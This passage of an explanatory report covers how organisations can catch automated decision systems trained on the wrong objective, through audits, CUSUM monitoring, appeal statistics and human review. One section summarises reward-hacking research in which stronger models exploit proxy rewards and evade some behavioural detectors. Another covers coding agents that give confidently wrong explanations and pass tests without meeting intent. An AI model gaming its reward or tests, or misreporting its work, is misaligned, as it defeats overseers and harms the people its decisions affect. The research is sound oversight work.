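To find a wrong objective, the office needs information that did not come from the investigators. A second proxy, another imperfect measure of the same thing, is easy to get, and the yearly tax record could serve as one. If the model stops a claim because of undeclared income and the tax record later shows the claimant was under the yearly limit, at least one of the two is wrong, and a caseworker should find out which.

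A second proxy is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. The tax record would reveal the error in the fruit picker's case but not in the landlord's, since cash rent is missing from both sources. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had a worse version of this problem, because it counted the kind of clicks that the new reward was built on. In the health-care study, by contrast, diagnoses and blood tests disagreed sharply with cost, which revealed the fault.

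The office can also split outcomes by group. Suppose 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims come from people with steady pay and 2,000 from people with uneven pay, and it stops 400 claims in each group, or 5 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. The gap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove an error, because people with uneven pay might conceal income more often. Researchers also disagree about which gaps count as unfair. Software can recompute these gaps after every batch of decisions, but if it measures them against the investigators' label, the model will appear equally accurate for both groups, much as the health-care algorithm looked fair when judged by cost.

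The most informative measurement is the random sample described earlier, which caseworkers decide afresh to give the office a reference standard. It has to include claims the model paid as well as claims it stopped, because a sample of stopped claims alone would never include the landlord.

A wrong decision in the sample could come from a specification error or from a bad prediction. The office can tell which by having an experienced investigator decide the same files in the old way. If the investigator would also have stopped the fruit picker's payments, the model predicted its label correctly, and a more accurate model would have stopped them too.

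### How large an audit must be

Finding that some decisions are wrong takes little time. If the model wrongly stops 2 per cent of all claims, as in the earlier example of 200 in 10,000, a random sample of 200 claims has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one wrongly stopped claim. Showing that the errors fall more heavily on one group than another takes much longer.

Suppose the claimants divide into two equal groups, and the true rate of wrongful refusal is 10 per cent in one and 12 per cent in the other. The usual formula for the number of audited claims needed in each group is

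*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value *z*₁ is 1.96 if the office accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap that does not exist, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that does. The first factor comes to about 7.85 and the second to 0.1956. Dividing their product by 0.02², or 0.0004, gives about 3,840 claims per group.

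An office that audits 1 per cent of its 10,000 monthly claims gets 50 audited claims per group each month and needs about 77 months, more than six years, to detect the difference between the groups. Auditing 20 per cent gives 1,000 per group and shortens this to about 4 months, but takes much more staff time. Each month, the second group has 100 more wrongful refusals than it would at the first group's rate, which adds up to about 7,700 over 77 months and 400 over four.

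Because the gap is squared in the formula, large differences show up much sooner. For rates of 10 and 14 per cent, the office would need about 1,030 claims per group. Differences in rare errors are harder to detect. If the model wrongly stops 1.8 per cent of claims in one region and 2.2 per cent in another, the relative gap is about as large as before, but the office needs some 19,200 claims per region. If it audits 1 per cent of claims, collecting that many would take 32 years.

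The office can review fewer files by drawing its sample from the claims that the model stopped. Suppose the model stops 400 claims a month in each region, 90 of them wrongly in the first region and 110 in the second. These are the same errors as before, but they now make up 22.5 and 27.5 per cent of the files that caseworkers open, so about 1,170 files per region are enough. However, caseworkers who read only stopped claims never open the landlord's file, so the office also needs a second, smaller sample of the claims it paid.

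Choosing the right groups helps even more. Suppose that 40 of the 400 stops among steady earners are wrong, and 160 of the 400 among uneven earners. Checking about 30 stopped claims from each group would usually reveal the difference between 10 per cent and 40 per cent. Comparing regions takes 40 times as many files, even though the same 200 stops are wrong, because the error has little to do with region.

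People are unlikely to compare steady with uneven earners until they suspect that pay patterns matter. But if they test every split they can think of, some gaps will probably appear by chance. With 20 unrelated comparisons at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one gap that does not exist. It is more sensible to read the first few dozen wrong decisions, look for what they have in common, and then test that idea on a fresh sample.

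### Checking every month

The calculation above assumes that the office collects all its files and then tests once. In practice it will want to test every month, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The trigger suggested earlier was five wrongful stops in a random sample of 200 claims. If the office considers a rate of 1 per cent tolerable, and that is the true rate, a sample will contain two wrongful stops on average, but chance alone will produce five or more in about 5 per cent of months. Over a year, the office has a 47 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

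Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which inspectors can run with pencil and paper. Each month the office updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of wrongful stops in month *t*'s sample, and *k* is an allowance set between the tolerable number and the number the office wants to catch. If two is tolerable and four is not, *k* can be three. A month with fewer than *k* wrongful stops lowers the total, though never below zero, and a month with more raises it. Suppose the samples contain 4, 3, 5 and 4 wrongful stops. The total goes to 1, 1, 3 and 4. If the office has set its limit at 4, the alarm goes off in the fourth month, although no single month's count stood out.

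The table compares four rules for samples of 200 claims. The averages come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of wrongful stops in a sample.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average wait for a false alarm (true rate 1%) | Average wait for a true alarm (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more in one month | 19 months | 2.7 months |
| Six or more in one month | 62 months | 4.7 months |
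| Running total reaches 2 | 16 months | 2.4 months |
| Running total reaches 4 | 88 months | 4.2 months |

Raising the CUSUM limit from 2 to 4 makes false alarms much rarer but adds almost two months to the detection delay. Every sequential test involves this trade-off. Applied to the same files, CUSUM with a limit of 4 is still faster and less prone to false alarms than waiting for six wrongful stops in one month.

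For specification errors, the choice of allowance, *k*, matters more than the choice of test. If an office uses the model's own first year as its norm, it will find about four wrongful stops a month, set *k* at five, and rarely get an alarm. If it instead bases *k* on the rate that the law or the public would tolerate, an error present from the first day will show up within months.

### When outcomes are late, missing or altered

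Waiting to see how cases turn out commonly goes wrong in three ways, but an owner will be tempted to do it because fresh decisions by caseworkers are expensive.

Outcome data can arrive too late. If tax records reach the benefits office nine months after the tax year ends, the office must wait 21 months to check a claim it stopped in the first month of that year. If it wrongly stops 200 claims a month, it will have stopped about 4,200 by then. An audit avoids this delay because caseworkers can ask for payslips straight away.

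Outcomes can also be missing for some decisions, a problem known as selective labels. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Feng and colleagues trace one form of the problem to medical testing, where a test's result can decide whether the patient gets the biopsy that would show if the test was right.

Suppose 100 people in a screened group have a disease, and the test detects 80 of them. Doctors take a biopsy from everyone who tests positive but from only one in ten of those who test negative, so they confirm the 80 cases and discover about 2 of the 20 that the test missed. The test then seems to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98 per cent, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If the doctors chose the one in ten at random, they can correct the figure by counting each missed case they discover as ten. If they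 chose the patients who looked most ill, they can't make this correction because they don't know how many missed cases each discovered one represents.

The benefits office has selective labels too. People whose payments stop may appeal, and the appeals show which stops were wrong, but nobody appeals against being paid. Monitoring appeals would therefore reveal some of the fruit pickers whose payments were wrongly stopped, but none of the landlords who were wrongly paid. If the office reacted only to appeals, it would slowly become more lenient without becoming more accurate.

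Finally, a decision can change the outcome that the owner hopes to learn from. For example, a hospital model that predicts which patients will return as emergencies within 30 days will look less accurate if doctors act on its predictions and prevent some of those returns. Suppose it marks 100 patients as high risk, and 60 of them would return if nobody did anything. Doctors arrange an early follow-up appointment for all 100, which prevents half of the returns. Only 30 patients come back, so the model appears to have been right about 30 per cent of the patients it marked, rather than 60 per cent.

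The effect can also hide an error. If the office stops the fruit picker's payments, he may take a second job to pay the rent, and by the end of the year his income may be over the limit. The tax record would then seem to confirm the office's decision. Caseworkers therefore have to judge whether he was entitled to the payments on the day of the decision.

### Six procedures for a hospital model

The hospital example comes from a case study by Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration. They compare six ways of monitoring such a model, each pairing one of three criteria with one of two data sources.

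The first criterion is average reliability. Of the patients whom the model marks as likely to return, enough must return, and of those it marks as safe, enough must not. The second criterion requires the same within each of several named subgroups. The third and strictest triggers an alarm if the predicted probabilities are too extreme for any subgroup, for example if the model gives patients a 90 per cent risk of returning when 70 per cent of them return.

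The data can come from ordinary practice, where doctors decide who gets a follow-up appointment, or from an experiment in which the hospital assigns appointments partly at random. To undo the effect of the appointments on the first two criteria, Feng and colleagues weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If only one in ten patients of a certain kind goes without an appointment, each patient without one counts as ten. The method fails if doctors give every such patient an appointment, because there are then no patients without one to count. This is more likely when the model is accurate and doctors trust it.

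| Criterion | What it requires in ordinary practice | What it requires in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability | A preliminary study of how doctors choose; some patients of every kind under each treatment; records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome | Some chance of either treatment for every patient |
| Reliability in each subgroup | The same, plus a list of subgroups and a threshold for each | The same, plus a list of subgroups and a threshold for each |
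| No over-confident predictions | Records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome; a list of subgroups and a tolerance | A list of subgroups and a tolerance |

Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients. At the 500th patient, the relation between patients' details and their risk of return suddenly changed. They varied the size of the change, the treatment under which it occurred, and whether it affected everybody, a subgroup that the monitor was watching, or a subgroup that only partly overlapped with the watched one. They ran CUSUM versions of all six procedures, along with a naive one that ignored how doctors responded to the model.

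The naive procedure was the quickest when the change affected everyone, partly because the doctors' appointments had already made the model look worse as soon as it came into use. In other situations it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that allowed for the appointments, the check for over-confident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its lead tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few people. The experiment sped up detection when the change concerned patients who got an appointment, which was the less common treatment in ordinary practice, but slowed it down when the change concerned the other patients. Feng and colleagues consider the over-confidence check on data from ordinary practice a reasonable choice for this hospital.

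When a check compares a model's predictions with what happened, instead of with the model's past performance, an alarm might mean that the model has become worse or that it was badly calibrated to begin with. This ambiguity is a nuisance for someone who wants to detect drift, but the check is useful for finding an old error because it doesn't treat the model's past performance as correct.

All six procedures still use readmission as the outcome. A patient who dies at home or gives up on the hospital therefore counts as a success, even if the hospital's real aim is to keep people well. Feng and colleagues also mention that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model had earlier marked as high risk, so the prediction may help cause the readmission it predicted. Statistical adjustment can correct for who received which treatment, but somebody still has to check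 whether the outcome fits the hospital's purpose.

### Why a good proxy can fail suddenly

The benefits office's model has so far been wrong at a steady rate. A system can also serve its purpose well for a long time and then fail when its owner makes it better at pursuing the encoded objective. Suppose the office replaces its model with one that learns by trial and error, and rewards it for every stopped claim that nobody appeals. The reward looks reasonable because, when investigators decided which claims to stop, most of the stops that nobody appealed were correct. A weak system would learn to stop the obvious frauds, but a stronger one might learn to stop valid claims from people who never appeal because they cannot read the letter.

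Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this kind of failure in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained models of very different sizes on them, and scored the results with the true reward, which the models never received. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the models grew. In four of these, the fall was sudden, which the researchers call a "phase transition".

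In one traffic simulation, the true aim was short journeys and the proxy was high average speed. Small models let the cars they controlled join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the models stopped those cars on the slip road permanently. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the people on the slip road never arrived. The change was sudden, probably because small models could not find or carry out the harmful strategy, and until a model can, raising the proxy also serves the true aim.

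A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy reward peaked. In most cases it was clearly positive both times, though lower the second time, and the models still did badly on the true reward. A single check that two measures are correlated is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that improving one will improve the other.

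*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later gave this a mathematical form. It starts from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind, such as the way people usually drive. A proxy counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a system optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In ordinary traffic, speed and short journeys go together. Drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation contains almost no information about what happens if a car does.

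Their main theorem puts a floor under the true result. Let *G* be the change in true reward compared with the base policy and *P* the change in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

*G* ≥ (1/*r*) × [*P* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It becomes very large when the system often does things the base policy rarely does. The theorem applies only when the base policy has some chance of doing everything the system does.

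Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If the system raises the proxy by 0.8 while χ² is 1, the floor is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25. If stronger optimisation raises the proxy by 1.0 but increases χ² to 4, the floor drops to (1.0 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25. The true reward may still have risen, but the owner can no longer infer that from the proxy.

The theorem suggests monitoring χ², which an owner can estimate without knowing the true reward. It also suggests subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested optimisation with and without this penalty in five settings, including three of Pan's simulations and a language model. In the traffic simulation, the base policy scored −2,280 on the true reward, where closer to zero is better. Optimising the proxy without the penalty lowered the score to −57,380, while optimising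 with it raised the score to −1,150. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The base policy scored 16.37, compared with 9.16 after optimisation without the penalty and 16.94 with it. The penalty that developers already use did almost as well, at 16.81.

These results are encouraging, but the reported scores use the penalty strength that did best on the true reward in each setting. An owner would need a reference standard to make the same choice. The value of *r* also depends on the true reward, so the floor is only as accurate as the audit used to estimate *r*. Staying close to the base policy is safe only if that policy was acceptable. In the benefits office, the base policy is the investigators' old habits, which are the source of the error.

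A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it compares. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compared a suspect model's actions, step by step, with those of a trusted one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on their scale. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic task but 45 per cent on the epidemic task. Another scored 88 per cent on the epidemic task but 57 per cent on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The test was small, with 10 to 23 models per task.

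Such detectors can miss small differences that add up over time. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example from the blood-sugar simulation, a model that gave slightly less insulin at each step was hard to tell from the base policy by its actions, yet it left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The same could happen in the benefits office. If a new version raises a seasonal worker's monthly risk of a wrongful stop from 1 to 3 per cent, few people would notice in any one month, but the chance of at least one such stop in a year rises from 11 to 31 per cent. To see this, the office has to follow claimants over time as well as count decisions.

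Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from a visible trend is not enough to catch sudden failures. Audits on a fixed schedule can return three good results and then a terrible one because the system changed in between. The benefits office should draw a new sample whenever it changes the model, the training data or the range of things the system may do, preferably before the new version decides real claims. If the old and new versions disagree on 300 of a month's 10,000 claims, caseworkers can find out which version is better by deciding only those 300. This comparison misses errors that both versions share, so the office also has to continue random sampling.

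## Can the person who reviews each decision catch it?

Random samples take staff time, and many offices already pay someone to review each decision before it takes effect. Lawmakers often treat this reviewer as the main safeguard against a faulty system. In the benefits office, a caseworker would see the model's prediction, read the claim, and either confirm the stop or reverse it.

Reversing wrong decisions does little to help reviewers notice that the office trained its model on the wrong objective. Suppose the model wrongly stops 200 claims a month and the reviewers reverse half of those stops. A hundred households keep their money, but the model wrongly stops another 200 claims the next month. The tribunal members who heard Robodebt appeals were in this position.

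### What one caseworker can see

In the earlier example of two equal groups of claimants, the office wrongly refused 10 per cent of claims in one group and 12 per cent in the other. Suppose a caseworker reviews 40 claims a day, all from the worse-treated group. Her cases would include an average of 4.8 wrongful refusals a day, compared with 4.0 for a colleague who reviews 40 claims from the other group. That difference of 0.8 is small compared with the chance variation in her own daily count, which has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 2. Three wrongful refusals on Monday and seven on Tuesday would be unremarkable, and on about one day in three she would have fewer than her colleague.

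If the two of them wrote down every wrongful refusal, they would need 96 working days to reach the 3,840 claims per group that the audit calculation required. Most queues also mix the groups, which makes the gap at any one desk even smaller. But reviewing 10,000 claims a month at this pace takes about 12 caseworkers, and if they pooled their records, they would have enough claims in 16 working days.

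This arithmetic holds only if the caseworker can recognize a wrongful refusal. At 40 claims a day, she has about 11 minutes for each. That is long enough to spot a misread decimal point in a wage, but not to obtain the claimant's bank statements.

More time may not help a reviewer catch a specification error either. The office trained its model on investigators' decisions, and a reviewer who used to be an investigator learned to read payslips the same way they do. The fruit picker's uneven pay looks suspicious to her, so she confirms the cut the model predicted. In the earlier example, a model that matched the investigators perfectly got 500 claims wrong in a month. If the same investigators reviewed its decisions, they would reverse none. Managers could easily take the absence of overrides as evidence that the model works.

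Sometimes nobody has settled what the right decision would be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this problem for the EU's AI law, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseer of a hiring system has to check accuracy and protect applicants from discrimination, but a company may consider its selection process fair despite figures that suggest otherwise. The paper raises the question of whether the overseer would then have to follow the software provider's idea of fairness. Views of the right outcome can also change over time. Without an agreed answer, it is hard even to tell whether a reviewer deferred too much to the machine.

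### Automation bias and the policies that rely on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker who passes the landlord's claim because the model did not flag it makes an error of omission. She makes an error of commission if she confirms the fruit picker's stop even though his file shows a yearly total under the limit.

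Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean case review, in which a person exercises judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He found three approaches to oversight in these documents, and argues that the evidence supports none of them.

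Twenty of the documents, including the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green objects that under this wording, any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction, so an agency has a reason to add somebody who approves everything. Many of these laws also let people request human review of an automated decision afterwards. That helps only those who know about the right and have the means to use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

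Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion. Ten of these concern risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, whose developers and users point out that staff are free to override a score. Green's examples show people both trusting a system too much and overriding one badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. When judges in several US jurisdictions departed from their tools' advice, it was frequently to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

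The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. Judges can already overrule their tools, with the results just described. Explanations are meant to help reviewers understand the algorithm, but in some experiments they led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias, the tendency to depend too much on a system's advice, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

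A tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again covers only part of what a judge has to consider, and its supporters expect the judge to supply the rest. But in simulated bail and sentencing decisions described in Green's survey, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A narrow objective can therefore influence the judgement of the person who is supposed to make up for it.

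Green also argues that these policies legitimise faulty systems by reassuring the public and shifting blame to junior staff. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that changes none. Another example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent.

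These cases make the charge plausible, but they do not measure how often a promise of human review leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has since taken a similar view of human review, warning that it is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes and that organisations should not use it to deflect accountability.

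### Experiments on reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for performance at work, and then decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither.

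Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the applicants they chose did well. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. Both AIs showed a grade for each applicant and the reasons behind it.

The experiment made the fault unusually easy to notice. The researchers told participants who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed separate marks for gender and nationality, such as two minus signs beside "Female". These participants still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's, and they rated it as equally fair.

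Neither AI had much influence. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But this weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals with the generic AI favoured men more, and Italians less, than those without AI. The size of the gender effect is unclear. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that a preference for women became a bias against them, as does the summary of the full report. But the full report's results section describes a smaller preference for women overall, and a reversal into a bias against them among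 male professionals.

The professionals were free to reject the discriminatory advice and knew enough to do so. Interviews with 13 of them suggest why many did not try. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The sample is small, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job, but a caseworker with a monthly target might reason in the same way.

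*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same group, finds a similar pattern with newer systems. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The results vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one office.

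These figures measure performance against the answers that each experimenter counted as correct, so they are limited as evidence about a wrong objective. Suppose the benefits office scored its reviewers against the investigators' old decisions. A model that always matched those decisions would score 100 per cent, and any change a reviewer made would count as a mistake, even if she was right to pay the fruit picker.

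In the Joint Research Centre's banking task, too, the professionals with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid about 110 points on average, but would have earned about 120 by always following its advice. The second figure may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants. On these figures, overriding the AI reduced the points earned, but following it meant favouring men and Germans.

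### Where review has helped

Some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County in the United States, staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in a 2020 evaluation that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, even though the county asks for a written justification and a supervisor's approval when they override the tool.

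This is evidence against the claim that reviewers simply approve whatever they see. But the screeners were catching faulty scores, and a screener can notice that a score does not fit the report without asking whether removal from home is the right thing to predict. If the authorities tended to remove children too readily from a certain kind of family, an accurate score would predict those removals too, and staff with the same tendency would find the score reasonable.

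*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) looked at how fairly lists of job candidates treated men and women. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, recruiters produced fairer lists than the AI did alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only pick one of the two people on the screen. A reviewer who can search may find people the system left out, a chance that someone who reviews only stopped claims doesn't have.

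Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's suggestion when they made a preliminary decision before seeing it. The recruiters worked in the opposite order, so the order may matter less than making the reviewer do some of the work independently. In the benefits office, a caseworker could write down her own decision on a claim before the screen shows the model's. This would keep her from copying the model, but she may have learned the same habits as the investigators.

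Feedback may help with the habits. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of those studies gave participants little opportunity to learn. When participants received explanations of the AI's advice and feedback on how their decisions turned out, the human and AI together tended to outperform whichever was better alone. When participants received explanations without feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better one alone. The comparison is between studies that may also differ in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

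The benefits office would have to choose carefully what feedback it gives reviewers. If they learn each week what an investigator would have done, they will get better at agreeing with the model. Only feedback from a reference standard could teach them that uneven pay proves little.

Reviewers may become less alert over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his experiments increasingly relied on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later went wrong, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure. The benefits office could do this by occasionally adding claims with decisions known to be wrong to the queue, including some like the fruit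 picker's that investigators would have got wrong.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively, and that meeting all four is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conditions as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the benefits office, they are much harder to meet for someone who has to catch a wrong objective than for someone who has to reverse one wrongful stop.

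| Condition | To reverse one wrongful stop | To catch a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the means to intervene | Authority to restore the payment | Authority to suspend the model, or quick access to somebody who has it |
| Epistemic access: enough knowledge to recognise the risk and reduce it | The claimant's file and the benefit rules | Records of many decisions, a reference standard, and knowledge of what the model learned to predict |
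| Self-control: being in charge of one's own actions, for instance not too tired | Enough time and rest to read the file properly | Time away from the queue to look for patterns |
| Fitting intentions: the motivation to do the job properly | A wish to decide the claim correctly | Willingness to question an objective that the employer chose |

A well-run office could meet the conditions in the middle column, but a caseworker who handles 40 separate files a day largely cannot meet those in the last column. The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows how the last condition can fail when others hold. The professionals had the final choice and had read a warning about the AI, but their pay depended on how well their applicants did, and some of those interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines.

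Reviewers can easily run out of time, as Faas and colleagues saw in four workshops. People with a background in computer science or psychology checked the marks an AI had given to students' answers. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes for 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with other approaches, such as learning where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline cases.

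Concentrating on borderline cases makes sense for catching prediction errors, which are more likely when a model's confidence is low, but it is a poor way to find a specification error. If investigators nearly always cut claims with uneven pay, the model will have high confidence in its prediction for the fruit picker's claim, and the reviewer will put that claim last.

### When the system takes many steps

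A software agent is an AI system that plans its own work and carries it out with tools such as databases and email. Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with an agent that requests payslips, looks up tax records, works out the claimant's income and writes the decision letter. If this takes 20 steps, a caseworker with 11 minutes per claim has about half a minute to check each step. The letter may look correct even if the agent used the wrong tax year.

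Programmers already have some experience of this kind of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about their coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, for example by listing files that the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and checked its finished work. They rarely watched it while it was working, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks. The agent's explanations of its reasoning were not a dependable substitute for watching it, and one developer estimated that 10 per cent of them were wrong but confidently stated.

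The developers found the finished code hard to check because they had not written it and had to review it again after every correction, so they took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, and many skimmed its work for anything that looked odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent, which Dhanorkar and colleagues see as a sign of automation bias. One developer compared two agents' answers and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents given the same faulty instruction can easily agree on the wrong result.

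Accepting code once it passed its tests was the shortcut that matters most when the objective is wrong. A software test is a short program that checks whether the code does what somebody decided it should do, so a set of tests encodes an objective. One developer thought that people might stop reading the code if they could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. Without that guarantee, an agent's code can pass every test and still not do what the designer wanted.

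Agents do offer reviewers one advantage, because somebody who drafts a plan with an agent reads at least part of its objective in plain language, while the caseworker who reviews the model's decisions may never learn which label it was trained on. Suppose the plan for the benefits office includes the line "stop payment if income in any month exceeds one-twelfth of the yearly limit". A caseworker who knows the rules could see from that line that the agent will stop payments to seasonal workers who are entitled to them, and could correct it before the agent decides any claims. She would still have to check that the agent followed the corrected plan.

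The developers were well placed to do this work. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, with generous computing budgets and early access to new tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to find oversight harder.

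## Can complaints, audits and incident reports catch it?

A caseworker who reviews individual decisions seldom has the evidence to question the model's objective, but people outside her team may have some of it. The fruit picker knows what he earned over the year, and an engineer in another department may know which label the model learned from. Their knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can change the objective.

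### Why a high reversal rate is ambiguous

An appeal adds facts that the office lacked when it stopped the payment. The fruit picker can send a year of payslips, and a tribunal applies the law to them without considering what an investigator would have done. Successful appeals can therefore serve as a small reference standard, although claimants choose which decisions the tribunal reviews.

Suppose two benefits offices each stop 800 claims a month.

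| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims stopped wrongly | 200 | 40 |
| Appeals from people stopped wrongly (all succeed) | 36 | 36 |
| Appeals from people stopped rightly (all fail) | 4 | 4 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful stops that nobody appeals | 164 | 4 |

In Office A, 25 per cent of the stops are wrong and most of the people affected do not appeal. In Office B, 5 per cent are wrong and nearly everyone affected appeals, perhaps because a local charity helps with the forms. Both offices report 40 appeals and 36 reversals.

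The share of stops that are wrong, *e*, is

*e* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

where *a* is the share of stops that people appeal, *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* is the share of wrong decisions among the stops that nobody appealed. Appeal statistics give *a* and *r* but say nothing about *u*. In both offices *a* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.9, so all the statistics establish is that between 4.5 and 99.5 per cent of the stops are wrong.

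Caseworkers can find out by drawing 50 of the 760 unappealed stops at random and deciding them afresh. On average, they would find about 11 wrongful stops in Office A, and they would usually find none in Office B.

### Appeals against American health insurers

Appeal figures from the United States cover many more decisions. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, one part of it, the government pays private insurers to provide cover, and the insurers require approval in advance, called prior authorization, for many expensive treatments. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials,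 and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials. Not all of the denials involved AI, and the published figures do not show which ones did.

If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the formula gives a share of wrong denials between 9 and 98 per cent. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some denials may have been reversed only because the doctor had left a document out of the original request.

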